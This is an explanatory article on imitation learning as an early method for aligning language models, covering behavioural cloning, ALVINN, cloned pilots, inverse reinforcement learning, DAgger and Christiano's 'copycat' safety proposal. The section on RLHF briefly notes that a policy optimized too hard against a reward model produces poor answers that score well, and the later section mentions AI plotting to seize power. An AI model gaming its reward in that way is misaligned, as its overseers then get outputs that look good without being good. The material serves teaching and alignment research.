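# Imitation learning from human demonstrations as an early way to align pretrained models

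## What it means to train a model by demonstration

Imitation learning trains a computer program to do a task by copying recorded examples of someone doing it. Researchers call the examples demonstrations and whoever produced them the expert, even if that person is an ordinary driver or a contractor typing answers to questions. Engineers used the method on cars and helicopters long before anyone applied it to chatbots, and its appeal has stayed the same. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) observe in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that for many tasks, showing the desired behaviour is simple but designing a reward that would produce it is hard. For example, plenty of people can write a good explanation of the moon landing for a small child, but nobody has a formula for what makes one good. Around 2020, this made imitation learning the simplest way to turn a large language model into a program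 that does what its user intends, which is all that "aligning" a model means in most of this literature.

### Likely text and useful text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, mostly from the internet, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

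Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) state in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following the user's instructions helpfully and safely. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. If someone asks GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model may well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang.

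This is a reasonable continuation, because a line like that on a web page could easily belong to a list of exercises and be followed by another exercise. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at the pattern as if the request were on a random web page. The version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback began its answer with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". *The Turking Test* (2020) tested pretrained models on the written instructions that crowdworkers receive and found a similar problem. One common error was generating more instructions instead of following the given ones.

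The problem seems to persist as models improve. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the much stronger base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

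Both versions had the fact, which suggests that demonstrations may bring out abilities a model already has. Ouyang and colleagues give a similar example. They showed GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper would, but over repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time, so it had the ability but did not use it reliably. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the further training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. An argument based on the amount of training is suggestive at best, and Lambert thinks this view fits light further training better than the heavy kind that leading models now receive.

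A user can get around part of the problem without any training by writing the prompt so that a useful answer is also the likely continuation, for example by putting "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. Training on demonstrations changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations, so the user can ask the question without special formatting.

### Writing as a series of actions

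The vocabulary of imitation learning comes from control problems, where a program acts, the world changes, and the program acts again. At each step the program is in some state (for a car, what the camera shows) and takes some action (a turn of the wheel). A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, usually written π(action | state). A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and the horizon is the number of steps in it. A demonstration is a trajectory from the expert's policy.

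Text generation fits this scheme fairly naturally. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus everything written since as the state, the next token as the action, and the full output as the trajectory. The horizon is the length of the output in tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. On this view, a pretrained model is already a policy for continuing web pages before anyone fine-tunes it.

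When a language model writes, each new state is the old text plus the token the model just chose, so every state after the first is partly the model's own doing. A car's next state, by contrast, depends on the road and the other drivers as well as the steering. Stopping is also an action for a language model, and Llama failed at it when it rambled about 2006. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat the end-of-text marker as one more token the model may choose, and they argue that fine-tuning teaches a model when to elaborate and when to stop as well as what to write.

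(Usage varies on one point. Work on training from human feedback often counts a complete answer as a single action, which makes the horizon one, as Lambert explains. Here the horizon counts tokens unless the text states otherwise.)

### The behavioural cloning loss

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the demonstrations as a long list of problems with known solutions: in this state, the expert did that. Ordinary supervised learning then fits the policy to the list. The number that training tries to make small, the loss, is

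loss = − Σ log π(demonstrated token | text so far)

where the sum runs over every token of every demonstrated answer and the logarithm is the natural one. If the policy gives the expert's token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. As the probability falls towards 0, the token's contribution grows without limit.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses a demonstration in which the prompt asks where the capital of the US is and the expert answers "Washington, DC". As a simplified illustration, we can treat the answer as three tokens, leave out the end marker, and invent probabilities for the model before and after training.

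| Demonstrated token | Probability before | −log | Probability after | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| , | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| DC | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Loss | | 2.41 | | 0.79 |

The comma accounts for two thirds of the loss at the start because the model gave it little probability, so training can reduce the loss most there. Adding the logarithms of the token probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the loss also measures how probable the whole answer is. Training raises the chance of producing exactly "Washington, DC" from 0.09 to about 0.46. This is why Foster and colleagues can treat minimizing the loss, a sum over single tokens, as fitting the expert's distribution over entire trajectories.

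Supervised fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained model on chosen pairs of prompt and answer. When the answers are demonstrations, it is behavioural cloning. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it is normally summed over the answer only. Special formatting tokens mark where the prompt ends and the answer begins, and the training code multiplies the loss on everything before that point by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the practical reason that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. A more principled reason is that the prompt is not an action taken by the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) extends the same rule to models that use tools, where search results and other outside text arrive in the middle of a trajectory, so that the loss covers only tokens the policy produced.

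The formula doesn't measure the quality of the expert's answer, so a model that copies a mediocre answer exactly still gets a perfect loss. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents behavioural cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally. Foster and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any expert. They measure success by how far the learner's results fall short of the expert's, on a reward that the learner never sees. Their approach seems the better way to think about contractors who write answers for pay.

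### KL divergence, comparisons and RLHF

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same actions, it is the sum of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)), which is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Suppose an expert answers a question "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once, while a model gives each answer probability 0.5. The divergence of the expert from the model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two gives about 0.51, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on which distribution comes first. Behavioural cloning reduces the KL divergence with the expert first, and *Learning Representative Trajectories of Dynamical Systems via Domain-Adaptive Imitation* (2023) defines the method that way. The average loss equals this divergence plus a constant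 that reflects how much the expert's own answers vary and that training cannot remove.

A demonstration shows one acceptable answer, while a comparison records which of two answers a person judged better. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about how to answer a professor's email on a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite apology with a new deadline. The comparison pairs that reply with a worse one, which advises the student to plead a busy schedule and let the professor deal with it, and marks the first as better. Labellers can produce many comparisons at once by ranking several answers. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

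A reward model turns these judgements into a score. It is usually a language model whose final layer has been changed to return a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of choice, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If A scores one point more than B, this probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable, again by reducing a sum of −log probabilities. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their labellers' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

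Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. It normally starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, a recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes well-scored answers more probable and poorly scored ones less so. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, optimizing too hard for its scores can produce badly written answers that score well. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty of β × log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) from the score, where π is the current policy, π₀ is the model at the start of this stage and β is a constant they choose. If an answer has become twenty times as probable and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is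 the KL divergence of the new policy from the old. Unlike behavioural cloning, RLHF trains the model on text it wrote itself, and some of the training signal makes poor answers less probable.

### Where the demonstrations run out

The behavioural cloning loss covers only states that an expert's trajectory passed through. In the worked example, these are the question alone, the question followed by "Washington", and the question followed by "Washington" and a comma. After training, the model still begins with a different token one time in five. The demonstration doesn't cover the resulting state, so what the model writes next depends on its pretraining and on how it generalises from what it learnt in other states. Builders of self-driving cars met this problem early, when small steering errors grew into larger ones. Demonstrations can also fall short without such errors, because the person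 who wrote the answer may have known something the model does not, or the user may want something that no available expert can do.

How a model learns to act where no demonstration shows it what to do depends partly on coverage, the extent to which the demonstrations include the situations and actions the model will need, but other factors must matter too. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on comparisons as well as demonstrations, and found that it could write a story in French on request although over 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. The same model also explained at some length why people might need to eat socks after meditating, and they suspected this was because too few of the training prompts had contained a false premise.

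## Copying drivers and pilots, and why small errors grow, 1988 to 2011

### A van that learned from its driver

In the late 1980s researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested their driving programs on the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van with a camera, a laser range finder and several computers on board. The usual approach was to decide which features of the road mattered, write code to detect them, and write more code to turn their positions into a steering command. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau gave the whole job to a small neural network. (The name stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network.)

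Pomerleau trained the first version on artificial images instead of a human driver's example, because collecting enough real road images seemed too difficult. He wrote a program that drew 1,200 road scenes and paired each with the correct steering direction. The trained network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. A conventional program had recently driven the same course twice as fast on better hardware. The network was attractive because it took less time to develop. Once the scene generator existed, training took half an hour, whereas the conventional system had needed many months of tuning.

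The artificial roads soon became the method's main weakness. Pomerleau explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on gentle curves could not handle sharper ones on the test road. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the model meets in use. Realistic multi-lane or off-road scenes would also have required a far more elaborate generator. Pomerleau instead trained the network while a person drove, with the camera image as the input and the person's steering as the desired output.

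By then the network was very small. Its input was a camera image reduced to a grid of 30 by 32 points, or 960 numbers. These fed 5 intermediate units, which fed 30 output units ranging from a sharp left turn to a sharp right, so the network had about 5,000 connections to adjust. The training target was a bell curve across the output units, centred on the driver's steering direction, rather than a single active unit. A unit at distance d from that direction had a target of e^(−d²/10), so the target was 1 for the unit at the centre, about 0.90 for its neighbours, and about 0.67 for the next units out. Similar views of the road therefore had similar targets, which made the task easier to learn.

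Pomerleau saw two problems with training the network on a human driver. The first was that on a long straight stretch, the network would receive hundreds of similar images, lose what it had learnt about bends, and learn always to steer straight ahead. The second was that a competent driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the training examples would never include the view from a van that had drifted towards the verge, or show how to steer back. The network would sometimes drift when it drove by itself, and it would then have no example of what to do.

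To create the missing views, software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared up to 1.75 metres out of position. It moved the nearby parts of the picture further than the distant parts to keep the perspective right. It also corrected the driver's steering direction for each shifted image, to allow for the extra distance from the road's centre. Each real image became 15 training examples, 14 of which showed situations the driver had avoided.

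To deal with repetition, the program kept a store of 200 examples and replaced 15 of them each time a new image arrived. It dropped the ten that the network already handled best, mostly views of straight road, and another five at random so that the driver's occasional steering mistakes would not build up in the store. About 50 rounds were enough. They took around five minutes, during which the person drove roughly a third of a mile at about 4 miles per hour. On these figures, the network learnt from about 50 camera images and 700 altered copies of them.

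With this training, ALVINN drove on a dirt road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, including stretches it had never encountered. It used a separate network for each type of road. It reached 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed and more than twice the speed of any other camera- or sensor-based system on the same vehicle. The runs were up to half a mile long and ended at the end of the road or at a difficult intersection. Pomerleau had already described a weakness at junctions in 1988. At a fork, the network could produce two very different steering directions, one for each branch, and swing between them.

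These results show that copying could work on a real road with very little human effort. It is less clear how much the shifted images contributed, because Pomerleau gives no results for a network trained without them. The method also relied on being able to calculate, from the geometry of the camera and the road, how a van 50 centimetres too far to the left should steer, without asking the driver. Few other tasks have a formula for correcting the expert's answer when the situation changes.

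### Clones of pilots in a flight simulator

The name for this kind of copying, "behavioural cloning", came from a different group. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* (Slovene for "behavioural cloning with machine learning methods"), credit Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, with both proposing and naming it. They explain that the method is useful because people who control fast-moving systems can show their skill but can hardly describe it. Operators are unaware of many of their own reactions, so an interview would miss most of what a recording captures.

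*Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples* applies the term "behavioural cloning" to work by Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie from 1990 and to a more ambitious experiment of 1992, in which Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie cloned the behaviour of people flying a simulated Cessna. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the 1992 experiment. Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned back to the left, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the action and the state of the aircraft, including its speed, altitude, position and angles. Each flight produced up to 1,000 events, and the dataset had about 90,000.

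The learner was C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which are nested if-then questions. One complete rule it produced for take-off was to hold the stick level if the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise to pull back hard if the aircraft was moving. The simulator applied each action after a delay, so the nose rose to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot usually achieved.

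Estimating that delay was one of several ways the researchers had to help the learner. People take at least a second to react to something unexpected, so each action belongs with the state of the aircraft a moment earlier. The researchers also trained on one pilot at a time, because pilots had different habits. For example, a pilot can hold a steady altitude with the throttle or with repeated small elevator movements. Finally, they divided the flight into seven stages and built four trees for each stage, one for each control, or 28 trees per pilot. Handwritten code decided when to move to the next stage.

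The autopilots flew the route very smoothly. Human flight logs are full of lapses of attention and the corrections that follow them. C4.5 removes branches of a decision tree that rest on little evidence, and this seems to have removed the lapses too. Bain and Sammut call this the "clean-up effect". A copy can be better than its original in one respect, because mistakes that vary from flight to flight tend to cancel out while the underlying skill remains.

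The clones did badly in conditions the recordings didn't cover. Camacho and Brazdil (2001) list a lack of robustness among the findings of the 1992 experiment and a later one in 1994. Bain and Sammut write that a clone could fail entirely in a situation beyond the range of its training data, and that changed starting conditions or disturbances could cause trouble. The dataset was far larger than Pomerleau's 50 images, but every flight in it followed the same plan, so more flights along that plan would have added examples of states the clone already handled.

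Adding noise during training helped somewhat. Bain and Sammut thought the deeper fault was that the clone had no representation of a goal. The take-off rule connects a nose angle to a stick movement without referring to the goal of getting off the ground, so when that movement no longer works, the clone can't use the rule to work out an alternative. Their remedy was to learn the pilot's goals separately from the actions that achieve them.

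### Inferring the goal instead of the action

Inverse reinforcement learning takes that idea further. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that measures how good each situation or action is, and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for the reverse problem of finding a reward for which the observed behaviour would be the best choice. A program could then use that reward to plan its own actions, including in places the expert never went. If the reward inferred from the driver was highest near the centre of the lane, a program with a model of how the van responds to steering could plan a return from the verge without having seen anyone do so.

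Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since every policy then does equally well. Doubling a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the size of the numbers is arbitrary too. These cases are easy to rule out by convention, but others are not. A driver who always stays in lane on a marked highway may want to be in the middle of the lane, to stay a fixed distance from the yellow line, or to avoid the grass. All three goals produce the same recordings but would lead to different driving on a road with no yellow line. Telling the goals apart requires demonstrations on a road where they conflict, so inferring a reward also depends on which situations the demonstrations cover.

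ALVINN, which Pomerleau trained by behavioural cloning, developed detectors for painted lines when trained on the highway and for the road's edges when trained on single-lane roads. In both cases, training found whatever image features correlated with the driver's steering, and nothing in the data distinguished features that mattered to the driver from those that happened to be there.

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. They assumed that it is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Suppose the features for driving are the number of seconds spent in lane and the number of sharp turns, and an expert's run has 95 seconds in lane and 2 sharp turns. The expert's total reward is then 95a + 2b, where a and b are the weights. A learner that averages the same feature totals earns the same average reward, whatever a and b are. It can therefore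 do as well as the expert by matching those totals, without discovering what the expert really wanted.

To reach that match, their algorithm alternates between two steps. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes this as a contest between two programs. One looks for weights that score the expert above every policy found so far. The other uses reinforcement learning to find a new policy that scores well under those weights. The algorithm stops when no choice of weights separates the expert from the learner. Abbeel and Ng called the weighted sum a reward function but, as Christiano notes, stressed that it need not be the reward anyone actually cares about. Christiano calls it a classifier because it is used to tell the expert from the learner.

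On this reading, the method is still imitation. It will not do better than the expert, and it will reproduce any quirk that the features can measure. It also depends on the learner being able to do what the expert does. In Christiano's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the program cannot learn to do. Because collecting stars is then the surest sign of a human player, the algorithm rewards it, and the program may spend the game chasing stars and score far fewer points than it could have.

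The approach had some striking successes, especially in flying model helicopters. Abbeel, Adam Coates and Ng used it to produce flips, rolls, loops and engine-off landings. But it requires much more than behavioural cloning does. Someone has to choose the features, and the learner has to practise, in a simulator or in the world, every time the weights change. Behavioural cloning needs only the recordings, so it remained the default, and researchers had good reason to find out exactly how badly it could fail.

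### How a rare mistake becomes a large cost

Standard supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same source as training cases, whatever the model does. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions determine which states it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, as a result, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can grow as fast as the square of the task's length.

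A task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the states that the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability e. In the worst case, the learner's first mistake leads it into unfamiliar states and it never recovers, so that step and every later step cost 1.

For the first mistake to happen at step t, the learner must get the previous t − 1 steps right and then slip. The probability of this is (1 − e)^(t−1) × e. The mistake spoils T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible values of t gives the expected number of spoiled steps:

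expected spoiled steps = Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1)(T − t + 1), for t from 1 to T

When mistakes are rare, (1 − e)^(t−1) is close to 1, so the sum is roughly e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2, or about eT²/2. It grows with the square of T because a longer task offers more chances to make the first mistake and has more steps left for that mistake to spoil.

With e = 0.001, one mistake in a thousand steps, the exact sums come out as follows.

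| Steps in the task (T) | Spoiled steps if each mistake costs one step | Spoiled steps with no recovery | Upper limit, e × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 steps to 200 doubles the expected number of spoiled steps if each mistake affects only its own step, and nearly quadruples it if each mistake spoils the rest of the run. The growth slows for very long tasks because the number of spoiled steps cannot exceed the length of the run. Even so, when mistakes spoil everything after them, a learner that is right 99.9% of the time loses on average over a third of a 1,000-step run.

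The last column is the limit that Ross and Bagnell proved. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it in the form used here, in which the learner's expected cost is at most the expert's plus e × T². This limit is about twice the estimate above because it allows the error rate to differ from step to step, with e as the average. The chance of any mistake during the run is then at most the sum of the rates, e × T, and a mistake can affect at most T steps.

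No general proof could establish a smaller limit. Suppose a learner errs 10% of the time at the first step and never errs afterwards in states the expert visits. Its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001. But one run in ten goes wrong for all 100 steps, so the expected damage is 10 steps, exactly e × T². Ross and colleagues cite an imitation example from Ross and Bagnell in which the expected damage has this form.

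They also cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen that is closer to writing than to driving. A model learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it relies on its own previous prediction. Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes corresponds to a string of yes-or-no outputs in which one slip makes every later output wrong until a second slip reverses it. If the chance of a slip at each step is e = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 for a model that always receives the correct previous item.

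The quadratic growth in errors is a worst case, because the bound covers learners and tasks of every kind. A van that drifts ten centimetres usually gives its network much the same input as a van in the middle of the road, and the next steering command brings it back. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the quadratic growth can be avoided under some conditions. The practical conclusion in 2010 was that copying the expert more accurately in the expert's own states would not be enough, and that the learner needed training in the states it reached by itself.

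### DAgger and the learner's own mistakes

Getting that training requires online imitation, in which the expert says what to do in situations the learner has reached. Offline imitation uses only a fixed set of recordings. Ross and Bagnell had proposed two online methods in 2010, but both had practical faults. One trained a separate policy for every step of the task, which is impractical when a task has thousands of steps. The other, SMILe, produced a mixture of policies and picked one at random at each step, so a poor policy from early in training could still be picked.

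Ross and colleagues replaced them with a simpler procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which they presented at a conference in 2011. It produces a single policy and works as a loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings, as in behavioural cloning.
2. Let the current policy do the task and save every state it reaches, including the bad ones.
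3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs of state and action to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

The last step is to keep the policy that performs best on a validation test. Early policies can be so bad that they mostly visit states a better policy would never see. To limit this waste, the expert can take control for some fraction of the steps in the first few rounds while the program continues to collect data. Like the shifted images used to train ALVINN, the loop supplies examples of recovery, but it can do so for any task. The learner's own mistakes show which recoveries are necessary, and the expert supplies the correct actions, which Pomerleau could calculate for ALVINN.

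DAgger's guaranteed bound on cost grows in proportion to T instead of T squared, provided that mistakes are recoverable. Ross and colleagues express this condition with a number u, the most that one wrong action by the learner can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. If the wrong action makes a van drift slightly, u might be the two or three steps the expert needs to straighten up, but if it sends the van over a cliff, u is nearly the whole remaining run.

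The linear bound comes from handing control of a run from the expert to the learner one step at a time. At first the expert controls every step. Each move of the handover point one step later lets the learner control one more step before the expert takes over. This changes the cost only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's, which happens with probability e and adds at most u. After T such moves the learner controls the entire run, so the total expected extra cost is at most u × T × e. If u is 3, a task of 200 steps with an error rate of 0.001 has an expected extra cost of at most 0.6 steps, compared with the earlier limit of 40. If u is as large as T, the bound is again e × T² and guarantees no improvement from online training.

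The e in this argument is the error rate in the states the learner visits. Behavioural cloning controls only the rate in the states the expert visits, which can be much lower. DAgger controls the learner's rate by treating training as a repeated game, in which the learner chooses a policy and then sees which states it leads to. An algorithm for such a game has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property for the loss functions in the DAgger paper. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one of the policies must then meet the linear bound to within a constant.

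This guarantee may be weak if the learner's model is too simple. The error rate e in the final bound is the one that the best available policy achieves on all the collected states, which are more varied than the expert's, and e may be large if the model can't copy the expert in all of them. The proof also assumes that the loss function is strongly convex, which suits the simple linear models of 2011 better than today's deep neural networks.

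### Karts, Mario and handwriting

The experiments compare DAgger with plain behavioural cloning on the same amount of data, a comparison missing from the ALVINN work. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart, Ross and colleagues used a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a linear controller learnt to steer from images of 25 by 19 pixels. Training ran for 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 images per lap.

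Behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps. The expert's laps were nearly identical, so later ones added little, and none showed how to recover from the edge of the track. SMILe still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds, while DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. Since the controller and the amount of data were the same throughout, the difference must be due to the states from which the data was collected.

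Super Mario Bros. shows more clearly which examples were missing. The aim was to get Mario as far as possible through randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The expert jumped well before reaching each obstacle, so it never stood right up against one. The behavioural clone sometimes ended up against an obstacle, had no example of what to do there, and stayed stuck until time ran out. More demonstrations barely changed its score. DAgger's early policies got stuck in the same way, but the expert then labelled those moments, and later policies learnt to jump free. The simplest version of DAgger travelled 2,980 units on average, and a version in which the expert shared control in the early rounds reached 3,030.

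Both scores are still well short of a full stage. Part of the reason may be that the expert was a planning program that had complete access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact result of any move. The learner had only features of the visible scene, so no number of labels would let it copy a jump that depended on information it did not have.

In a third test, a program read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess about the previous letter to help identify the next. Reading every letter in isolation gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter, the equivalent of behavioural cloning, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain is modest, and Ross and colleagues point out that the previous guess is only a small part of the input, since the program always has the image of the current letter to correct it. Compounding errors therefore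 matter more in tasks where the learner's earlier actions have more influence on what it faces next.

### What the expert has to do

DAgger requires more work from the expert than behavioural cloning, which can use recordings of people doing what they would have done anyway. ALVINN's driver only had to drive for five minutes, and software then produced 14 extra examples from each image. In the kart experiment, 20 rounds of about 1,000 images required some 20,000 steering labels, most of them for a kart that the learner was driving badly. The Mario experiment collected 5,000 labels a round, or 100,000 in all, from a planning program, a task that would be very tedious for a person. The handwriting test needed no extra labelling, because the correct letter stays the same whatever the program guessed before it.

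Labelling is also an odd task for a skilled person. Urbančič and Bratko's operators could show their skill but not describe it, and DAgger requires something in between. Experts have to say what they would do at a given instant, without feeling the steering wheel respond and without having taken the actions that led up to that instant. With a real vehicle, the learner must also be allowed to get into dangerous situations before an expert can label the right response to them. Giving the expert partial control makes the early rounds safer, but it also means the learner makes fewer mistakes for the expert to correct.

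## Imitating humans as a proposal for safe AI, from 2015

Pomerleau and Ross copied experts because it was a practical way to get a vehicle round a course. Around 2015, Paul Christiano considered imitation as a way to make AI safe. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring action may find one that nobody wanted, and a more capable AI searches better. An AI that only copied a person might avoid this problem however capable it became.

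### The copycat agent

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes an agent called a "copycat", which predicts how its user would act and then acts the same way. This is attractive for safety because the agent should never do anything the user wouldn't do. For example, the user can be confident that it won't plot to seize power over the world, unless the user would do the same in its place. Nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance or write a score that accounts for them all. The protection depends on the user, however, because an agent that copies a reckless person will also act recklessly.

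The proposal resembled existing practice. Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems already copied human labellers and translation systems copied human translators. He worried that such methods might stop working as they grew, and that developers would then replace them with something else. He did not expect the methods themselves to become dangerous.

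*Against mimicry* first deals with some easy objections. One is that a user is never in the AI's situation, with a robot's arms and sensors. Christiano suggests imagining that the user operates the AI by remote control, so that the user's commands have the same format as the AI's outputs. The user may see things that the sensors miss, but the AI can still predict from the sensor readings what the user would probably do.

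The user may also be bad at the task. Robots, for example, already do things that would be very hard for a person steering them by hand. In that case, Christiano suggests copying a person who has help from another AI. Finally, predicting a person looks like a roundabout way to solve the problems that person is solving. Christiano replies that the predictor can use ordinary AI methods as tools, for example by running a planning algorithm to predict which plan someone will follow.

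### The robot that always fails

Christiano's main objection is that people and machines have different abilities, so a realistic machine cannot copy a person exactly in any rich domain. It can only behave similarly, and the most similar behaviour may be useless.

Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. The three possible outcomes are a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse. Let f be the probability that the robot's pile collapses, and 1 − f the probability that it completes a slow stack. The user would want f to be 0.

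When the robot's distribution is the first argument of the KL divergence, a robot that always fails has a divergence of 1 × ln(1/0.05), which is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the robot ever completes a slow stack, the sum includes (1 − f) × ln((1 − f)/0), which is infinite because the person never stacks slowly. Always failing is therefore the only policy with a finite divergence.

With the person first, the sum always includes 0.95 × ln(0.95/0), because the robot never manages a fast stack. The divergence is therefore infinite for every policy and cannot be used to rank them. Behavioural cloning tries to reduce the divergence in this direction. Real neural networks usually give every action at least a small probability, which makes the divergence finite but does not fix the ranking. A robot that managed a fast stack once in a thousand trials and failed in all the others would have a divergence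 of about 6.36. If it instead failed in only 5% of trials and stacked slowly in the rest, the divergence would be higher, at 6.51, because no demonstration contains a slow stack and giving probability to one does not lower the divergence.

Other measures give similar results:

| Measure | Always fails | Fails 5% of the time | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, robot first (lower is closer) | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
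| KL divergence, person first (lower is closer) | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Chance of matching the person in a trial (higher is closer) | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| Total variation distance (lower is closer) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is closer) | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The robot and the person can match only when both fail. If the robot fails with probability f, this happens with probability 0.05 × f, which is highest when the robot always fails. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For any f of 5% or more, it equals (0.95 + (f − 0.05) + (1 − f))/2 = 0.95, so a robot that fails 5% of the time has the same distance as one that always fails. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, keeps falling as f rises.

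Christiano adds that always failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person. This is true if the judge gives probabilities and is scored logarithmically, which corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon row. A judge who only has to say "robot" or "person" after one trial is right 97.5% of the time against any robot that fails at least 5% of the time.

Choosing a different measure may not solve the problem, because none of the measures considered here takes account of what the task is for. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) compares measures on an example in which drivers avoid a tree by going left or right equally often. The learner can only produce steering directions that cluster around one value. If it minimises KL divergence with the expert first, it spreads itself over both routes and often hits the tree. With the learner first,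 it settles on one side and gets past. Ke and colleagues therefore recommend putting the learner first, but in the block example that order most clearly favours failure.

The user wants the robot to build the stack slowly and successfully, which the person never demonstrates. A strict guarantee that the robot won't do anything the person wouldn't do would rule out the only good option. The problem is serious whenever a learner can reproduce an expert's failures more easily than their successes. The game-playing program that chased stars because human players collected them had a related fault, since it also tried to imitate behavior it could not match.

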